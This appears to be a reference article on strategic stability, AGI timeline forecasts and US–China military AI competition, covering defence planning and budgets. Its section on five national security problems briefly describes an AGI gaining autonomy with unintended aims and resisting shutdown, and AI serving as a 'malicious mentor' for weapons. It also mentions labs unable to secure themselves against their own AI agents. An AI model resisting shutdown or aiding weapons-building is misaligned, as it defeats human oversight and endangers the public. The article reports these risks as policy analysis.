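# Strategic stability and the military AI race when AGI is expected soon

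## What do strategic stability, an arms race and AGI mean?

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by rushing to build more arms. The idea came from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. For decades, debates about it centered on missiles, submarines and radars, and they now include artificial intelligence. Many officials, firms and forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level with some autonomy, to arrive around 2030. If such a system could give its owner a large military lead, then as soon as a government expects a rival to build one first, it has a reason to arm faster, sabotage the rival's work or even attack, whether or not the expectation is correct.

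The subject mainly concerns the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and most of the leading AI companies are based there. The debate takes its terms from nuclear strategy and AI research, and their meanings are not always consistent. "Superintelligence", for example, has had two quite different meanings in Washington since September 2026.

### Strategic stability

The closest thing to an official definition of strategic stability is a joint statement on future arms talks that Presidents George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev issued on 1 June 1990. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against racing to build superintelligence, calls it the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date. The two governments committed to seeking agreements that would make their forces harder to destroy and remove the incentive for a nuclear first strike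 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They singled out heavy missiles and land-based missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target (MIRVs). They agreed to tell each other every January what changes they planned to make to their strategic forces by the end of that year. They also promised further measures to prevent a nuclear war started by accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough". Current worries about AGI fit that last phrase closely, though the drafters were almost certainly not thinking of AI.

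Strategists usually divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. The 1990 commitments address both, although the statement does not use the terms. Crisis stability concerns the incentive to strike first during a confrontation. The preference for survivable weapons reduced that incentive, because a leader whose forces can survive an attack can wait. Arms-race stability concerns the incentive to build up forces in peacetime. The yearly exchange of plans helped with this, because a government that knows what its rival will deploy that year does not need to build for the worst case. Improving one kind of stability can weaken the other. A state that doubles its fleet of missile submarines has less reason to strike first in a crisis, but may well prompt its rival to build more weapons.

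Submarines are the standard example of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. In November 1960 the USS *George Washington* left port on the first American deterrent patrol with sixteen Polaris missiles aboard. A Soviet surprise attack might have hit bombers on their runways, but it could not have hit the submarine because the Soviets had no way to locate it.

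Counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's weapons, especially its nuclear forces, rather than its cities, works against this. The Cold War case that most alarmed American planners was the Soviet SS-18, a heavy missile that could carry ten warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 of them, enough to carry about 3,000 warheads. The United States had a little over 1,000 missile silos in the late 1970s, and attacking each with two warheads would have required about 2,100. Such a strike would not have disarmed the United States, because its submarines would have survived and could have retaliated, but the threat helped to justify the MX, a new American missile with ten warheads. The same arithmetic explains why the two presidents singled out MIRVs. A missile with ten warheads can threaten five silos if it is launched first, but its owner loses all ten if it is hit on the ground, so both sides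 have a reason to strike first.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of how such pressures arise between states that want only to be safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he explained that the steps one state takes for its own security make others less secure and provoke a response. He argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The danger is greatest when attack is easier and weapons look the same whatever their purpose. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to ring Moscow with interceptors against incoming missiles. The United States saw that these might also protect Moscow from retaliation after a Soviet first strike, and responded in part by putting several warheads on each missile so that some would get through. Those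 warheads later made counterforce attacks easier. Jervis's distinction between offence and defence is hard to apply to AI, since a model that finds flaws in software can help an owner repair them or an intruder exploit them.

In the ordinary sense, an arms race means that two or more states enlarge or improve their forces in response to each other. Writers on AI use the term much more broadly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no common definition of a race, though several contributors have in mind a contest to reach some unspecified weapon that AGI would make possible. The introduction also cites an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China. AI companies can compete commercially without any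 military build-up, and states can use AI to build up their forces even if nobody is pursuing AGI.

The 1990 model also assumed two arsenals of roughly equal size. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, and Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", which rests on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. On this view, China does not need parity as long as no American leader can count on destroying all of its weapons or intercepting those that are left. But a small force has less margin than a large one, so a technology that helped an attacker find mobile launchers, or a defender shoot down a few dozen missiles, would worry China sooner than Russia.

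### AGI and superintelligence

There is no agreed test for AGI. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd take it to mean human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks, and they call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". Both work at RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US military. Most of the definitions that Kreps and colleagues use describe a system that does important tasks at least as well as people, across a general range of subjects and with some autonomy.

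That leaves open whether human level means the average adult or the best specialist, and whether cognitive tasks include the planning and judgement needed to run a factory or a brigade. Brundage's forecast, in the same collection, covers most economically valuable tasks done on a computer, which excludes physical work. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, uses a much more demanding definition and expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability in scale and scope within a decade. Two officers who agree that AGI is five years away may therefore be preparing for systems with different capabilities.

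Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. Katzke and Futerman, who follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom here, write about superintelligence rather than AGI for a strategic reason. A state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and if progress were gradual, its rivals could keep up. They argue that only a sudden leap could give the first developer the decisive military advantage that advocates of a race assume. On their account, choosing a term therefore means assuming in advance either that developing the technology first matters most or that putting it to use does.

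In US government documents, "super intelligence" now has a second meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". He had suggested the change a week earlier at the United Nations, complaining that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The new term covers exactly what the old one did, which is whatever counts as AI under an existing statute. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises the statutory definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, which would include an email spam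 filter.

*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order does not change older regulations and contracts, and that only Congress can change the statute. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to draft a legal definition of the new term, without specifying whether the draft would be public. Meanwhile, use of the term has spread. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The name is not evidence that the government has, or thinks it has, a machine that outperforms people in most fields.

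Some members of Congress still use the older meaning. Days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence. Neither bill has become law. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, they mean AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The second criterion, danger, would cover even a system with an ordinary range of abilities if it were harmful enough. An American official who promotes "SI" and a senator who wants to ban superintelligence may therefore mean different things, and a foreign ministry translating both could confuse the two.

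### The military AI that already exists

Armed forces use a lot of AI, but very little of it resembles AGI. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to pick out vehicles and people in drone video, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. Software also helps choose targets. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark residents of Gaza as suspected militants. The army disputed the account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves over the last stretch of flight, when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Commanders and their staffs use decision-support tools to summarise reports and compare courses of action.

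In each of these cases, people have defined the machine's task in advance, even where it acts alone. Autonomy itself is decades old. The Phalanx gun, which warships have carried since 1980, can detect and shoot at an incoming missile without waiting for an order. A hypothetical AGI would differ in breadth. One system could plan a campaign, write the malware for it and design the sensors, without a new programme for each task. General-purpose language models have begun to blur this boundary, because a staff officer can put the same model to many uses, and without an agreed threshold it is hard to say when a system counts as AGI. The record of today's targeting software is weak evidence about AGI in either direction, since its successes do not show that a disarming strike is near and a far more capable system might not repeat its errors.

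### Five national security problems

Much of the policy debate uses a list of five national security problems that Mitre and Predd drew up in a RAND paper of February 2025. Mitre took the list to a Senate subcommittee the following month. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he first asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could, at the touch of a button, do the work of a million programmers as good as the top one per cent of people. He then sorted the possible consequences into the five problems.

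"Wonder weapons" are capabilities that emerge suddenly and give an advantage to whoever has them first. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on an enemy's networks so complete that the enemy cannot strike back in kind. The phrase adapts an old term for a disarming nuclear attack and extends the idea of counterforce to cyberspace. The example concerns retaliation by cyber means. The claim that AGI could also disable nuclear retaliation is much larger and needs its own argument.

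"Systemic shifts" are slower. AGI might change whether the advantage lies with forces that hide or forces that search, with a few precise weapons or masses of cheap ones, or with central or dispersed command. The balance between hiding and searching directly affects nuclear stability, because missile submarines and mobile launchers survive by hiding. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it.

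Two of the problems begin outside relations between governments. One, "empowered nonexperts", is that AGI could serve as a "malicious mentor" that walks untrained people through the steps to a dangerous weapon. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build one is a long way from building it, but he expects other advances to lower the practical barriers too. The other, "artificial entities", is that an AGI could gain enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, perhaps with aims its designers never intended. In the extreme case, it could resist being switched off.

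The last problem, "instability", is the race among states and companies for dominance. Their pursuit of superiority brings on the conflict it was supposed to deter.

Of the five, wonder weapons, systemic shifts and instability concern stability between states. Wonder weapons threaten crisis stability most directly, while systemic shifts mainly affect arms-race stability by giving each side reason to rebuild its forces. The other two can affect stability between states indirectly. If a terrorist group with AI help shut down a country's power grid, or a runaway system broke into its military networks, the victim might blame a rival government and retaliate. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, instead sees the main danger in the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups. He expects mutual nuclear vulnerability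 to outlast AGI.

Progress on one problem may make another worse, as Mitre stressed in a talk that NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises. For example, a government that kept its best models secret to keep them from terrorists would also leave rival governments guessing how far it had got.

### Acting on a belief

The fifth problem mainly concerns guesses of that kind. Mitre told the senators that what nations believe about AGI's feasibility, and about the advantage of being first, could matter as much as the technology. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Pennsylvania volume, likewise separates strategic reality from strategic perception. Even if a disarming strike with AGI is technically impossible, a leader who thinks a rival will soon be able to carry one out may order a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop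 the rival from becoming stronger later. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, locates the main danger in a long period before AGI arrives, when nobody can tell how far anyone else has come.

The Cold War "missile gap" is a precedent. After the launch of Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was racing ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim in 1960. Early in 1961 his administration sped up the Polaris and Minuteman programmes. By September American intelligence, helped by satellite photographs, had cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was in fact ahead, but it continued its build-up.

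For AGI, the comparable evidence so far is mostly preparation and advice. RAND has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations in which policymakers and executives rehearse the disruption that advanced AI might bring, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which nobody had yet demonstrated. A month later, Katzke and Futerman took the recommendation as a sign that the case for racing was gaining ground, but judged that it had not yet had much influence on American military or industrial policy.

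## How would expecting AGI by about 2030 change military planning?

Armed forces buy equipment that takes a decade or more to design and build and then serves for another thirty or forty years. A submarine ordered this year will probably still be at sea in the 2070s. If AGI arrives around 2030, that submarine will spend its whole working life in conditions its designers could only guess at. The weight planners should give this possibility depends on how likely AGI is to arrive that early, and the best-known forecasts differ by more than twenty years.

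### What the forecasters predict

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses its makers. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means that a leading company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The group uses this second milestone as its measure of AGI, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

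Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down. The AI Futures Project explained in August that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no allowance for government intervention. A defence ministry using these dates has to make its own estimate of how intervention would change them.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a question on when the first general AI system will be announced. On 26 October 2026, the median answer from about 1,900 forecasters was 8 November 2030. In late July, it was October 2032. The combined October forecast gave a one in four chance of arrival before late March 2028 and a three in four chance before October 2036. The criteria are demanding because the same system must pass a hard Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, which requires robotics.

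The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and practised forecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 per cent chance, according to the institute's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The survey counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed a professional in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

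These three forecasts are of different events, which explains some of the gap but not most of it. The Metaculus date is twenty years earlier than the institute's, even though only Metaculus requires robotics. Lee also discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to say whether the prediction came true.

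Company leaders have moved their AGI forecasts closer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years off. By October 2026 he had moved his forecast to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has also admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments take the subject seriously, which is a reason to discount it a little. Inc. Russia reported that in late November his co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. Such forecasts now appear in the trade press that officers read. On 19 November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

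### The trend behind the short dates

The short forecasts rest largely on measurements by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In April the AI Futures Project's two lead forecasters put the doubling time of this horizon at 4 and 4.5 months. A four-month doubling time means an eightfold increase every year. But in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

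By August the group preferred a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. For the simplest version of the method, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guessed that the speed-up was then about 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace the programmers altogether at a speed-up of 20. On those guesses, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so AI could replace the programmers in the spring of 2028.

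The first of those numbers is uncertain. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about 4, while a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2. (METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.) But even with a speed-up of 1.04, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten has a similar effect. The date is therefore not very sensitive to these inputs and depends much more on the assumption that growth stays exponential until then.

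The November forecast followed a METR investigation inside Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that METR spent eleven weeks there, examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the combined test score of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself now accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed. It also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this.

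In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI, in which the length of task that AI could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or the METR trend would predict. If he is right, the forecasts of early AGI extrapolate from the part of the work that was easiest to automate.

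The long forecasts have a poor recent record too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Practised forecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A panel that underestimates next year's test scores can still be right about 2050, but its median forecast deserves less weight than it would usually get for coming from experts.

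### How a date enters a defence plan

A planner who takes 2030 seriously will start with lead times, to see which decisions can wait for news about AI. Decisions on small drones can wait if a force can buy and field them within two years, but a new warship or bomber requires earlier commitments because its designers fix its size, range and main weapons long before it enters service. The US Air Force ran into this problem with the B-70, a bomber it began developing in the mid-1950s to fly very high at three times the speed of sound. By 1961, Soviet anti-aircraft missiles could reach such heights and American long-range missiles could do much of the bomber's job, so Kennedy cut the programme back to a few research aircraft.

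Long service lives prolong the problem. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior security officials and experts, uses the example of the Columbia class, the twelve submarines that will carry American nuclear missiles for most of this century. It supposes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Ten years at that pace would bring sensing by 2040 to the level planners would have expected in 2130. The last boat, with a planned life of 42 years, will retire in the early 2080s. Before the boat's first patrol, sensing would already be some fifty years past the level its designers had to allow for at the end of its life.

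The tenfold speedup is an assumption, but a much smaller one would still cause difficulty for planners. If the pace of science only doubled from 2030, the advances they expect by 2082 would arrive by 2056, about a third of the way through the last boat's service. Somebody would still have to turn those advances into a working sensor network, test it and deploy it across an ocean. Pruet and colleagues mention AI-assisted searches for better superconductors, which could make sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Planners have to choose a hull before they know whether anyone will be able to find the submarines.

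Expecting AGI soon also changes what a defence ministry should spend its research budget on. The Pentagon planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI already exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. If these systems do speed up science, a defence ministry gains more from access to them than from funding another laboratory. It should then spend its own money on work that AI cannot speed up, such as sea trials, test ranges and factories. But experts disagree about whether AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of chemistry into 25, while computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down by making wrong theories predict well enough that scientists keep them. If a state planned its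 research budget around faster science and AI slowed science down instead, it would end up weaker than a rival that had carried on as before.

This kind of uncertainty is the usual reason to hedge, which means buying something that keeps most of its value either way. The B-52 turned out to be a good hedge, though nobody bought it as one. It was designed to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union, and Boeing built the last one in 1962. But it had the range and room to carry weapons its designers didn't know about, and the Air Force intends to fly it into the 2050s. The equivalent today would be a ship with spare electrical power, space and cooling, or an order for four boats with an option on eight more, though both cost extra if nothing changes.

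Military plans would also have to cover AI laboratories and data centres. If a model trained in 2029 could decide a war, rival states would have reason to steal it, and its owner's government would have reason to defend the data centres that run it. *AI 2027* assumed that by now the leading company would be secure against criminal syndicates and disloyal staff. In August the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level, because they could not yet secure themselves against their own AI agents, and a foreign intelligence service is harder to stop than a criminal gang. Governments also need to know how quickly they could use civilian computing in an emergency. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long it takes to get that computing running after a decision to mobilise it, since a country with many scattered data centres may do worse in a crisis than one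 with fewer that its armed forces already know how to use.

Surprises are the hardest thing to plan for, and new weapons may now give less warning than they used to. Shipyards and missile tests are visible from space, but research inside a data centre may show nothing except its electricity use. One surprise came in early December 2026, when American security agencies and eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, called for a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reported the call while the details were still unclear. Armed forces cannot make that change in a week. Their old secrets may also be at risk, because a rival may have been storing intercepted messages for years in the hope of reading them later, and the United States keeps some information secret for 50 or 75 years.

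### A choice between two platforms

An invented example shows how a forecast can settle a purchase. A navy must choose now between two platforms for delivery in 2038. The specialised one is worth 100 if AGI has not arrived by then and 30 if it has, because AGI-designed sensors and weapons would make it easy to find and sink. The flexible one is worth 70 in either case. If *p* is the chance of AGI by 2038, the specialised platform is worth on average

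100 × (1 − *p*) + 30 × *p* = 100 − 70*p*.

This equals 70 when *p* is 30/70, or about 43 per cent. The navy should buy the flexible platform if *p* is higher than that, and the specialised one if it is lower.

The forecasts fall on opposite sides of the 43 per cent threshold. Metaculus gives a 75 per cent chance of a general AI system before October 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, an even chance that it comes by 2050. That implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and a lower one by 2038. Whether a navy should buy the ship therefore depends on which forecast it trusts.

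The threshold also depends on the other numbers, which are no better known than the date. If AGI would cut the specialised platform's value only to 60, the threshold rises to 75 per cent and even the Metaculus forecast barely supports the flexible ship. If AGI would make the platform worthless, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. An admiral and an AI researcher who agree on the date may still disagree about the purchase, because the admiral doubts that AGI would help an opponent detect vessels underwater.

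The example also stops in 2038, near the start of the ship's service life. On the institute's figures, the chance of AGI passes 43 per cent not long after 2050, when the ship would have perhaps twenty years of service left. Even the slower forecast is therefore a reason to leave room for change in the longest-lived equipment.

### Waiting, slow adoption and the risk of a race

One objection is that planners should wait for better evidence. Forecasts do change faster than a navy can redesign its ships. In April Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for AI that can replace programmers from early 2032 to mid-2030, and by November he expected the harder milestone of a superhuman researcher in 2027. Suppose, in the example, that *p* is 50 per cent and that by waiting two years the navy could learn for certain whether AGI will arrive by 2038. It would then buy the right platform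 each time and get 85 on average, against 70 for buying the flexible one today. Waiting is therefore better if the navy loses less than 15 from the delay. At a *p* of 80 per cent, that threshold falls to 6.

Real evidence will be much less certain than that, so these figures are upper limits. Pruet and colleagues add that the debate over dates is now largely between two years and ten, and that both are short compared with the time institutions take to change. They worry about a "false stability" in which costly preparation looks premature until it is too late. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, the engineer Eric Drexler suggests a middle course in which governments keep their current policies for now but prepare detailed plans for a sudden change of strategy, including cooperation with rivals, so that the plans are ready when the pressure comes. Such planning costs far less than building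 ships. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below half. He would reject any plan that needs more time than that, and any plan that fails if the AI arrives later.

The second objection is that armed forces take so long to absorb new technology that the date of an invention hardly matters. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they rearranged the work. A slow enough adoption can reverse the answer in the example. If a rival needs ten years to turn AGI into better forces, only AGI before the end of 2028 would threaten the ship by 2038, and the chance of that is about 30 per cent on Metaculus. The specialised ship is then the better choice, though it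 would not be with a five-year delay. A rough interpolation between the Metaculus figures puts the turning point at a delay of about nine years, so planners need to estimate how long adoption will take as much as when AGI will arrive.

Slow adoption gives less protection where an attacker needs few people and little new equipment. A rival army may take a decade to reorganise its brigades around AI, but an intelligence service that learns to break a code can use the discovery immediately, while the victim's forces will need years to replace the code. Expecting slow adoption is therefore a good reason not to rush to buy new platforms, but it doesn't justify leaving old weaknesses unfixed.

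The last objection is that acting on short timelines may start the race that people fear. Pruet and colleagues note that a state is less likely to strike first or escalate if it believes it has time to respond. A defence plan that treats 2030 as a deadline weakens that belief at home, and also among rivals if they read it. The median forecast on Metaculus, from only 91 people, is that someone will launch a crash programme for AGI by February 2028.

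How much a hedge alarms a rival depends on what it consists of. New encryption and better laboratory locks threaten nobody, but a thousand long-range attack drones are a threat whatever reason their owner gives, and the rival's planners will have to include them in their assessments. A government can also buy such drones quickly, so it has little to gain by ordering them before the evidence is available.

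## Are the United States, China and other states in an AGI arms race?

American politicians often describe AI as a race with China. In September 2026 Trump answered warnings about the technology with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing safety rules into law would lose the race, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. These statements show how leaders see the rivalry, but scholars of arms races look mainly at what states spend and why.

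### A test for arms races

The defence analyst Paul Scharre made the best-known case against the "arms race" label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more rivals of roughly comparable strength, whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. The rivalry, not domestic pressure, must cause the growth. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race is above 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

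Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably qualify as rivals of this kind, but he thought military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Private investment was much larger, but most of it had nothing to do with weapons, so counting it would make "arms race" even less accurate. He preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, and warned that armed forces that merely believed they were in a race might field AI before testing it properly.

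Scharre's spending figures are now six years old. In an AGI arms race, the build-up would also have to aim at AGI or respond to what a government expects a rival to do with it, a condition Scharre had no reason to discuss. A state that buys a million drones with today's software may be in an arms race, but not one over AGI.

### American budgets

The Trump administration asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon for fiscal year 2027, which is 44 per cent more than the amount enacted for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. An increase that large would easily exceed Wallace's threshold, even after inflation. But $350 billion of the request depends on a separate budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. Without that money, the increase would be about 9 per cent before inflation and probably below the threshold after inflation.

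Congress has been unenthusiastic about the separate bill. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated", and the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the money into the regular budget, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported in November. The committee's own bill would still provide the largest regular defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee names China first among the threats that justify the money and notes that the total is only 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

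AI's share of the request has grown a great deal since Scharre wrote. The administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, about 3 per cent of the total. The 0.7 per cent for 2020 covered research, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is too large to be explained by definitions alone. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, puts the whole category of new technology and autonomy at $102.5 billion in its *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*, all of it in the reconciliation package.

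Most of the rest of that category is for drones. The request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group rose about 240-fold, from $226 million to $54.6 billion, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, called the plan the largest American investment ever in drones and defences against them. Congress has offered much less so far. The House Appropriations Committee set aside $1 billion for the group, and the Senate bill an extra $3 billion.

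The drone money looks more like a response to the war in Ukraine than to Chinese progress towards AGI. Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties there, and the Pentagon wants cheap weapons in large numbers. When Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he said that "superintelligence" had helped to spread cheap, precise weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Those weapons already exist, so he almost certainly meant AI in general, which is how the government now uses the word.

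### What Washington has planned for AGI

The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which Hegseth signed on 9 January, contains the clearest official use of racing language. He wrote of an "AI arms race" and told the armed forces that "speed wins". He also told them to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. He ordered seven projects, each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One develops AI agents to help with battle management, from planning a campaign to choosing and striking targets. Another is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years".

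But Hegseth did not mention AGI in the strategy. One of his main targets is for the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, when anyone, including a rival, can already use them. The Pentagon is therefore racing to adopt AI faster than its rivals, and relies on private companies to invent it.

The United States has not adopted the "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme that a congressional commission called for in November 2024. The commission wanted the government to give AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and top priority for supplies. The administration compared its Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but that programme applies AI to scientific research. Congress took a more modest step on AGI the following month by setting up a committee in the annual defence policy law, the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535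 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

The committee's members include the deputy secretary of defence and the second-ranking officers of the services. Congress told them to write a policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, to forecast which technologies could lead there, and to work out how commanders could still override such systems. They must also assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by American adversaries. The word "any" leaves open whether China is pursuing AGI. The law shows that Congress takes planning for AGI seriously, but it does not fund an attempt to build AGI.

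The White House has concentrated on access to commercial models. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. In June, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed a memorandum ordering the security agencies to quickly adopt models from several suppliers and to build high-security computing centres for future systems. He named technological "overmatch" against every adversary as a goal. The computing centres would be equally useful whether the government expected AGI or only better versions of current models.

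The "super intelligence" measures since September add little to this. The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office but kept its mission and programmes, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Trump's Super Intelligence Force includes the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, but CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that its main job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

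There is more evidence for Scharre's worry about testing. In February 2026, a month after Hegseth's order to move faster, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Understaffing makes skipped tests harder to catch, though it does not show that anyone has skipped tests on military AI. Scharre's example of what haste can do is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to a schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

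### Chip export controls

The United States also tries to slow China down. It bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre later serves such customers.

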